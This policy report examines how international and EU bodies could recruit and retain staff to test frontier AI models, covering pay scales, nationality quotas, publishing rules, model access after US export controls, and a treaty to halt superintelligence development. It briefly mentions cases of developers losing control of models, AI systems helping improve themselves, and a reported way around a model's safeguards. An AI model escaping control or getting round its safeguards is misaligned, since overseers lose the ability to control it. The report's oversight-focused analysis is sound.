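The AI Act also created a panel of 60 outside experts who advise the AI Office and can alert it to serious risks. Members keep their existing jobs, so they take almost no pay cut and face no career setback from leaving and returning later. The panel's attractions have to make up only for the time members spend on it.

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience and a record of research on AI or its effects. Members serve renewable two-year terms. They get paid only for work that the AI Office requests and in which they take a named role. The Commission otherwise covers travel and, in some cases, living expenses. It does not specify a number of hours, but expects members to attend meetings regularly, prepare for them and comment on drafts.

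Members can't work for any provider of AI systems or have a contract with one, which rules out professors who consult for a developer as well as its current employees. They must also declare their financial interests and any employment, consultancy and research funding from the past five years. Former employees of developers can join, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

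At least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, and no country can have more than three. The European Commission's list of members includes at least one expert from every EU country and the maximum of three from seven of them. Eleven members come from other countries, one fewer than the limit. They include Yoshua Bengio and experts from the United States, Britain, China and Australia.

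A nationality quota does fairly little harm to a part-time panel. If the best expert on biological risks would be the panel's fourth Swede, the panel can appoint the second-best and still call the Swede as a witness at a hearing. A testing team of 38 is less able to make such substitutions, because each person may do work that nobody else can.

The Commission took almost a year to set up the panel, announcing the call on 16 June 2025 and appointing the members on 1 June 2026. Academics can tolerate such a delay because they don't have to resign or turn down other offers while they wait.

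### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. At most two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff can't serve. More than 2,600 people applied for the first 40 places, which the Assembly filled in February 2026 despite objections from the United States.

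The UN panel drew about 65 applicants for each place, but this is weak evidence of how many researchers would take a full-time UN job, because professors can join the panel and add to their reputation while keeping their salary. The nationality limit is 5% of the membership, the same as on the EU panel, but it matters more here because so many of the world's frontier AI researchers are in the United States. The panel can manage with two Americans because it assesses existing research and reports on it every year, but a testing laboratory probably couldn't.

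At the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, governments asked for the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed, came out in January 2025. Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated people to an advisory panel, while a separate group of researchers wrote the text. This let governments comment through their nominees without requiring the writers to come from 30 different countries. The UK institute, a public body with permanent staff, provides the secretariat that organises the part-time experts' work.

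### What part-time experts can do

Outside experts are most useful for questions that need good judgement and only a few days' work. They can decide which dangers to test for, check whether a test measures what it is meant to, or advise on whether a model belongs in the law's highest-risk category. On 9 October 2026 the EU panel held a special meeting on recent cases in which developers lost control of models, and on AI systems that help to improve themselves. A panel like this gives an office with few senior scientists access to people it could never hire. Its members don't depend on the Office for their living, so they can criticise it more freely than its staff can.

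Regular testing of unreleased models is much harder to do part-time. If each of the 60 panel members gave two days a month, the total would be 120 days a month, or the work of about six full-time staff. But a developer may share a model only a week or two before release, when many members will be teaching or travelling. The UK institute's quick report on Mythos required people who already had their tests running and could set aside their other work.

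Testers also have to maintain their software and secure computers and remember how the previous model behaved, which is tedious work for a professor with their own laboratory. Giving 60 people in more than 30 countries access to an unreleased model would increase the risk of a leak, and the developer would probably object. The Office can appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model, which would suit a long study of one danger, but it still needs its own staff for the tests it repeats on every new model.

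A panel can also help an organisation find full-time staff. According to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, Abate joined the EU panel in June 2026. He became the Office's lead scientific adviser soon afterwards. Part-time work lets both sides find out whether they suit each other before the expert resigns from another job. However, the Commission lists 13 of the 60 members as non-EU nationals, and the Office can't employ them unless they also hold an EU passport.

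## International staff rules tested against each draw

If governments set up a worldwide body to test frontier models, they would probably start from the staff rules of the United Nations and three technical bodies that check arms agreements: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the commission preparing for the nuclear test ban treaty (CTBTO), both in Vienna, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Their employees are international civil servants, who owe loyalty to the organisation and not to any state. Many of the rules that protect this loyalty would make it harder to recruit AI researchers, though pay is less of a problem than one might expect.

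### Pay in Geneva and Vienna

The UN and most of its agencies share one pay system, the common system. It follows the Noblemaire principle, under which an international organisation should pay enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid civil service, currently the United States. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC, 2026) explains that net pay in New York should be 10% to 20% above that of comparable US federal staff, after allowing for living costs. The ideal margin is 15%, and the current margin is 17%.

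The range dates from 1985, according to UN CEB's *Base salary scales for Professional and higher categories*. The International Civil Service Commission (ICSC) sometimes checks whether another government pays better than the United States. In 1981 it compared UN pay with West Germany's but couldn't put a reliable value on the pensions, and it found no reason to replace the United States as the comparator. The commission's 2025 report covers its latest study of the question. These checks cover only governments, so a rise in AI developers' salaries has no direct effect on UN pay.

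An experienced specialist at the UN is typically a P-4. ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories* lists gross pay of $109,324 for a new P-4 from January 2026. The UN deducts an internal tax of 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000 and 30% on the remaining $9,324, which leaves $86,027. Most countries don't tax UN salaries, and the UN refunds the tax that American staff pay on theirs.

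The UN then adds a "post adjustment", a percentage of net salary that reflects local living costs and exchange rates. *Post adjustment classification memo for May 2026* (Pagan, 2026) lists it as 90.7% for Switzerland, and *Post adjustment classification memo for January 2026* (Pagan, 2026) lists it as 53.1% for Austria. A new P-4 in Geneva therefore takes home $86,027 × 1.907, or about $164,000, before pension and insurance contributions. The table assumes $1.35 to the pound and the lowest step of each grade.

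| Grade | Net base salary | Take-home pay, Geneva | Take-home pay, Vienna |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-2 | $56,046 | £79,200 | £63,600 |
| P-3 | $71,335 | £100,800 | £80,900 |
| P-4 | $86,027 | £121,500 | £97,600 |
| P-5 | $103,165 | £145,700 | £117,000 |

The UK institute's usual maximum of £145,000 is about £88,600 after income tax and national insurance. A new P-4 in either Geneva or Vienna would take home more than that, and a new P-5 in Geneva would take home roughly what the institute's best-paid specialists earn before tax. The result doesn't depend much on the exchange rate, since the P-4 in Vienna would still take home more at $1.45 to the pound.

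Geneva's high prices change the comparison only a little. The UN's multipliers suggest that Geneva was about 6% more expensive than London in May, and that Vienna was about 13% cheaper than London in January. At London prices, the P-4's pay is worth around £114,000 in Geneva and £112,000 in Vienna, both more than a quarter above the take-home pay of the institute's level 7 staff. Staff who live outside their home country can also get a grant towards their children's education, up to the fourth year of university, which should help attract researchers with families.

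A developer's £260,000 salary comes to about £149,600 after UK tax. The mid-level researcher from the earlier comparison would be £77,000 a year worse off at the UK institute, but only £28,000 worse off in a P-4 post in Geneva. A tax exemption therefore helps recruitment more than most of the allowances public bodies have tried, though it still can't make up for lost equity.

The main problem with UN pay is how it treats young researchers. The UN Secretariat normally asks for at least two years' experience for a P-2 post, five for a P-3, seven for a P-4 and ten for a P-5. Xander Davies, who was leading a team at the UK institute at 25, would probably qualify only as a P-2. In Vienna he would take home £63,600, compared with £72,400 for someone in the middle of the institute's level 5. A founding treaty could let the director set grades by skill instead of years of experience. States would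 have little reason to object if this covered only technical posts.

### Higher rates for scarce skills

The common system allows limited extra pay for scarce skills. In 2015 the General Assembly approved a recruitment incentive for experts in highly specialised fields where an organisation can't otherwise find suitable people. It can add up to 25% of net base salary for each year of the contract. The maximum would be worth about £15,900 a year to a new P-4, raising take-home pay in Vienna to roughly £113,500. The ICSC's 2022 report reviews how organisations had used the incentive.

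The Noblemaire principle could justify higher pay than this. The usual comparison averages over many ordinary jobs, so a few well-paid American specialists barely affect it. If the commission instead compared AI testers with DARPA's best-paid specialists, the pay ceiling could rise a long way under the same principle. The US government also pays higher "special rates" in some occupations it has trouble filling, and the UN agencies' pay committee discussed a study of them in 1985, according to UN CEB.

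Member states are trying to reduce UN pay. In February 2026 ICSC held back New York's pay index by about 2.1% to keep the margin within its limit, and scaled back every other city's index by the same proportion. The General Assembly had also asked for options with a lower midpoint. The commission proposed to report on these in 2028 and to freeze New York net pay until the end of that year. If prices there rose by 3% a year, that pay would buy about 7% less by then, and the freeze would eventually affect pay in the other cities too.

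Staff representatives argue that UN pay is already too low. *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026), from FICSA, a federation of staff associations, cites the commission's finding that the US package was more generous than the UN's in 21 of 25 locations. This is compatible with the 17% margin, which compares net pay in New York and Washington, because the 25-location comparison also covers benefits. The World Bank and the OECD, which are outside the common system, pay considerably more.

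A founding treaty could likewise put an AI body outside the common system. Whether it would pay more depends on the member states, which would have to fund the higher salaries and are now looking for savings. An exception for a hundred AI researchers would cost them little, but finance ministries would expect other agencies to ask for the same for nuclear inspectors and epidemiologists, who are also scarce.

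### Nationality and the wait for a job

Article 101 of the UN Charter makes competence the "paramount consideration" in hiring and requires "due regard" for recruiting from as many countries as possible. The IAEA's statute ranks the two similarly. So neither text obliges an organisation to reject the best candidate because of nationality. In practice, though, the UN calculates a desirable range of posts for each member state, based on population, budget contribution and membership itself. Managers are under pressure to hire from countries below their range.

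A limit on staff per country matters more in frontier AI than in most fields, because so many of the researchers come from a few countries. Suppose 300 people apply for 30 posts, and 180 of them come from two countries. If ability is spread evenly, an open contest would take the best tenth of all applicants. With a limit of three staff per country, the body could hire only six of the 180. It would have to fill the other 24 posts with the best fifth of the remaining 120 applicants, while turning away stronger candidates from the two countries.

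The UN already exempts translators and interpreters from its geographical ranges, because it needs people with particular languages wherever they come from. A treaty could exempt model testers in the same way and spread the management and policy posts among the members instead. At the EU AI Office, even an unwritten wish for national balance has slowed hiring.

States have reasons to resist such an exemption. A government with no frontier developer might join an AI body partly so that its citizens can learn how the best models work. It would also be slow to trust tests carried out almost entirely by Americans and Britons. China and the United States would surely each reject a testing team made up of the other's nationals. The organisation could not exist without some balance between the two, even if that meant passing over good candidates.

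The Secretariat has long aimed to fill a post within about 120 days of advertising it, and often takes longer, which gives a developer plenty of time to make a counter-offer. Budget problems make the delays worse. For 2026 the Secretary-General proposed to cut the UN's regular budget by about 15% and its posts by nearly a fifth. Those cuts put many experienced administrators on the job market, and a new body could use some of them, but very few of the people losing their posts can attack a model's safeguards. The cuts also put pressure on managers to place existing staff before hiring from outside.

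A treaty creating a new organisation could let its director appoint specialists directly, as DARPA's director can. It could also let the organisation raise money from a few willing states, so that a UN cash crisis wouldn't freeze its hiring. Both are harder to arrange inside the UN Secretariat, where every member state has a say on posts.

### Mission when the employer is everybody

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. New staff promise to act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view" (United Nations, *Staff Regulations and Staff Rules, including provisional Staff Rules*, 2023).

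Some researchers would prefer an international post to working for one government. Ministers narrowed the UK institute's mission in a speech, and the White House rewrote the US centre's within months, but changing the purposes in a treaty usually takes the consent of many states. Researchers who think no single country should control advanced AI may also feel uneasy about a national body, much as Geoffrey Irving felt uneasy about a developer. An international post would remove that worry.

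But the rules limit what staff can do about their convictions. The Secretary-General can assign them to any UN activity or office. They also owe loyalty to the whole UN system, not just the organisation that employs them, according to an older text of the standards of conduct on the website of UNDP, the UN's development agency. Revised standards took effect in January 2026, according to FICSA's *Resolution from the UNGA on the Common System* (2026).

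The staff rules also bar employees from lobbying member states or expert groups to change a decision by the Secretary-General. A tester who believed the organisation was ignoring a dangerous model could report a breach of its rules internally, with protection against retaliation. If the organisation had followed its rules but made a bad judgement, the tester could argue with their managers or resign. The UK institute's staff are civil servants and can't campaign against ministers either, but they need to avoid offending far fewer governments.

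Slow decisions are probably worse for morale than the loyalty rules. Iran's hidden enrichment plant at Natanz became public in August 2002. The IAEA's board formally found Iran in breach of its obligations in September 2005, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran in December 2006. An inspector on a three-year contract could have arrived after the plant became public and left before the board's finding. An AI model that was the best in the world when testers raised the alarm would be obsolete long before such a process ended.

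Treaty drafting can partly fix this. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a surprise inspection of another member, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. A similar rule for AI could let staff publish a warning, or delay a release for 30 days, unless a large majority of states objected. Staff would then know that their findings could lead to action by default.

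But no state has yet demanded one of these chemical inspections. Governments avoid accusing each other because they expect to be accused in return, or because they need the other government's help elsewhere. A researcher who wants to have an effect should therefore look at how often states have let similar bodies use their powers. The UK institute has no such powers, but its staff can report a weakness to a developer and see it fixed within weeks. Many researchers would find that more satisfying than working for a body whose legal powers go unused.

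### Model access after the June 2026 controls

The best evidence on whether a multinational staff could test unreleased American models comes from June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Says US Limits Foreign Access To Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

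On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June. The episode lasted 18 days.

Under the first letter, a body with 40 testers from 25 countries would have lost all but its American staff. Moving the laboratory to California would not have helped, because the controls were based on nationality. They were the first known American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Brian Egan, a former legal adviser at the State Department and the National Security Council, discussed the "unprecedented" controls in *Legal Considerations Related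 to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (Just Security, 2026).

Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests it lacked that authority. One of Anthropic's customers, a firm with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down.

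These doubts do little to help an international body, because a developer will usually obey first and leave the dispute to the courts. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, warns that a series of such private letters can come to function as a rule without public debate. The government didn't publish the letter, and the reason for it is still disputed. Some reports cited a way around the model's safeguards, while another, from a single source, cited a China-linked group that had supposedly gained access. A body with Chinese staff would be exposed to both concerns.

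The second letter is more encouraging because it cleared people through their employer instead of one nationality at a time. A treaty could do the same for an AI body by requiring each member to issue a standing licence that covers all accredited staff. It could also state that supervised testing is not an export, which would settle the legal question about remote access and let testers in Vienna work on a model without the developer sending them a copy.

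No treaty could remove the reason for the controls, which is that the United States doesn't want Chinese or Russian intelligence services to learn what its best models can do. Article 100 of the UN Charter requires a Chinese employee of the UN to refuse instructions from Beijing, but China's 2017 intelligence law requires its citizens to help the state's intelligence work. American officials would expect the employee to follow the Chinese law. Beijing would have equal reason to doubt an American who tested a Chinese model and then returned to Washington.

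States can already refuse individual IAEA inspectors they distrust, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the most experienced. If an AI body had 40 testers and the United States barred 12 of them from testing its developers' models, those 12 could test only Chinese and open models. The body would still function, but it couldn't promise every recruit access to all the leading developers' models.

Developers also object that they might have nobody to sue if international staff leaked their secrets. UN staff promise to keep official information confidential even after they leave, but they have legal immunity for their official work, which only the Secretary-General can waive. A treaty could require the director to waive immunity in such cases, or set up a compensation fund. A company would still prefer a small national team of vetted testers, particularly if it already has a good relationship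 with one.

Access is also less secure when two parties can end it instead of one. If there is a one-in-five chance each year that a developer permanently stops sharing models, a recruit on a seven-year term can expect about 3.2 years of access. If the developer's government might independently end access too, with the same yearly chance, the recruit can expect about 1.7 years, less than a quarter of the term. The UK institute depends on the same two parties, as it learned in September 2026, but the British government can appeal to the US government as a close ally.

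### Approval to publish

UN staff need prior approval to speak to the press, accept speaking engagements or submit articles and books for publication if the subject relates to the UN's work. The rule also covers "any electronic dissemination". AI researchers often share results in a blog post or on a podcast within days, and a tester who had to wait for approval might find somebody else had already made the point. The UN also owns the copyright and any patents in work that staff do as part of their duties.

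The approval rule exempts anything done "in the normal course of official duties", so an organisation can allow plenty of publishing by making it part of the job. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, publishes its scientists' work in journals. In 2015 it classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, despite strong objections from manufacturers. An AI body could have a similar culture, and its founding treaty could protect that culture by giving the chief scientist the final decision on what to publish.

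But model testing involves more state secrets than cancer research. States would want to withhold anything that helps people build weapons or break into networks, as the UK institute already does. They would also want a say over reports that embarrass their own companies. The United States has paused its own centre's reports, so it is unlikely to let staff in Vienna publish what staff in Maryland could not. If several governments reviewed drafts, the least tolerant one would in effect decide what is published.

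Outside work is more restricted than publishing. UN staff must put their whole working time at the Secretary-General's disposal, and they need approval for any other occupation, paid or not. Under the United Nations' circular *Outside activities* (2006), the first requirement for approval is that the work doesn't conflict with their official functions. Staff can ask the Ethics Office for confidential advice beforehand, but it can't give approval, according to the United Nations' *Outside Activities fact sheet* (2022).

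Under UN rules, the UK institute's two research directors from Oxford would each have needed special permission to keep an academic job in the same field, and might have had to take leave from the university instead. A new body could write a standing permission for academic posts into its rules. States have no obvious reason to object, as long as the university doesn't take money from the developers whose models the professor tests.

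### Seven-year limits

International technical bodies already use tours of duty, on a larger scale than any AI testing body. The OPCW's staff regulations limit most staff to seven years of total service. The CTBTO applies the same limit to its professional staff, with exceptions when it would otherwise lose essential expertise. The IAEA usually starts professional staff on a three-year contract and normally caps their service at seven years, though some stay longer. Its statute requires it to keep its permanent staff to a minimum.

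States like limits on how long staff can serve because the limits bring in people with recent technical knowledge and share the posts among more countries. A seven-year limit also requires far less hiring than two-year terms would. Seven years is a long time away from frontier AI, but a researcher could leave after the first contract.

Staff who leave with less than five years in the UN's pension fund get back their own contributions with interest, but none of the employer's share, which is twice as large. The OPCW and the CTBTO avoid this penalty with provident funds, which are savings accounts that staff take with them when they leave. A new AI body could do the same with little opposition.

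The UN's post-employment restrictions, adopted in 2006, are fairly light for technical staff. They mainly bar people who dealt with suppliers from joining those suppliers for a year. A model tester could go straight to a developer, which helps recruitment but not the body's reputation. States that distrust each other's companies would probably insist on a waiting period, which would be expensive for short appointments.

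### Loans from companies and governments

Letting researchers take unpaid leave from a company while their shares keep vesting would remove most of the financial sacrifice, but the UN's rules make this almost impossible. Staff need prior approval to accept pay from any non-governmental source, and the Secretary-General may give it only in exceptional cases. They may not accept anything from a source that has, or wants, a contract with the UN, which could well include a company that sells it AI services.

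On a natural reading, shares that vest during service are a kind of pay from the developer. Even if a lawyer could argue that they reward earlier work, they would create the same conflict of interest as they do in a national testing body.

Governments can't make up the difference either. Staff may not accept remuneration from any government, and the United Nations' *Honours, gifts or renumeration from outside sources* (2006) states that this applies whatever the reason. If Britain wanted a leading British researcher to take a UN post, it couldn't add £100,000 a year to their salary. The ban exists because an official paid by a government would have a reason to favour it.

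In the 1990s, rich countries also lent the UN's peacekeeping department more than a hundred military officers free of charge. Poorer countries couldn't afford to do the same and objected that a few governments were in effect buying posts. In September 1997, General Assembly resolution 51/243 restricted the UN to using free staff either for a limited period, on very specialised work for which it has no expertise, or for urgent, temporary help with a new or larger task while the Assembly decides on its budget.

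AI testers would fit the first situation for a year or two. They could help set up a laboratory but not staff it permanently, because the UN is supposed to acquire the expertise itself rather than keep borrowing it.

The resolution doesn't bind the IAEA, which has its own board and uses borrowed specialists much more. A member state pays for a "cost-free expert", who works inside the agency under its director's authority. The United States has supported the agency's inspection work this way since the late 1970s. In a common version, the state gives the money to the agency, which employs the expert on its normal pay scale, so the expert receives no outside pay and takes no outside instructions.

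An AI body could use cost-free experts, paid for by sponsoring states, to get round hiring freezes and, if its members agreed, the geographical ranges too. Twenty experts at £200,000 each would cost those states £4 million a year, which any government with an AI testing programme could afford. The UK institute could send people who already know how to run the tests and take them back afterwards. The UN's staff rules allow this because the oath of loyalty doesn't prevent staff from working closely with a government under an agreement between that government and the UN.

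But cost-free experts paid on the normal scale still give up their equity. The arrangement provides more posts without making more people willing to take them, so most of the experts would come from national testing bodies and universities, and few from developers. The countries able to send good experts, mainly the United States, Britain and China, would also have the most to hide or to gain. A treaty could cap the number from each state, but the quarrel over influence that ended free staffing at the UN would probably start again as soon as the experts' findings had commercial consequences.

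### Staffing a body that halts frontier development

One proposal would change the job market as well as the staff rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes a treaty that would stop AI development before it produced systems far more capable than people. Its four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. They acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not exist.

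The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit slightly below what many near-frontier models already use. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and checks, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips.

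The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues want few governments involved in changing the rules, so that the agreement can keep up with the technology. This deals with the slow decisions that would frustrate recruits elsewhere, but it also means either founder could probably block action against itself.

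The plan also relies heavily on what states find out for themselves. Intelligence agencies would help locate chips, and the agreement would support separate American and Chinese efforts to check compliance. This is a sensible response to the distrust that makes multinational testing so hard, but it leaves the international staff with a smaller role. An ambitious researcher who wanted to catch a violation might therefore do better at a national agency.

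Most of the work would be inspection. Staff would check how chips were being used, interview researchers and follow up reports from whistleblowers. This would require hardware engineers and security specialists as much as people who can break a model's safeguards. Staff would have no new frontier models to see before release. Publishing would be harder because the treaty would restrict research that advances superintelligence or weakens verification, and the inspectors' best results might do both.

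Recruitment could still be easier than it is for any public body today. Developers that couldn't train larger models would need fewer researchers who know how to train them, and the value of the developers' shares would presumably fall. If the mid-level researcher's salary dropped from £260,000 to £150,000, the researcher would take home about £91,000 in London, less than a new P-4 takes home in Vienna.
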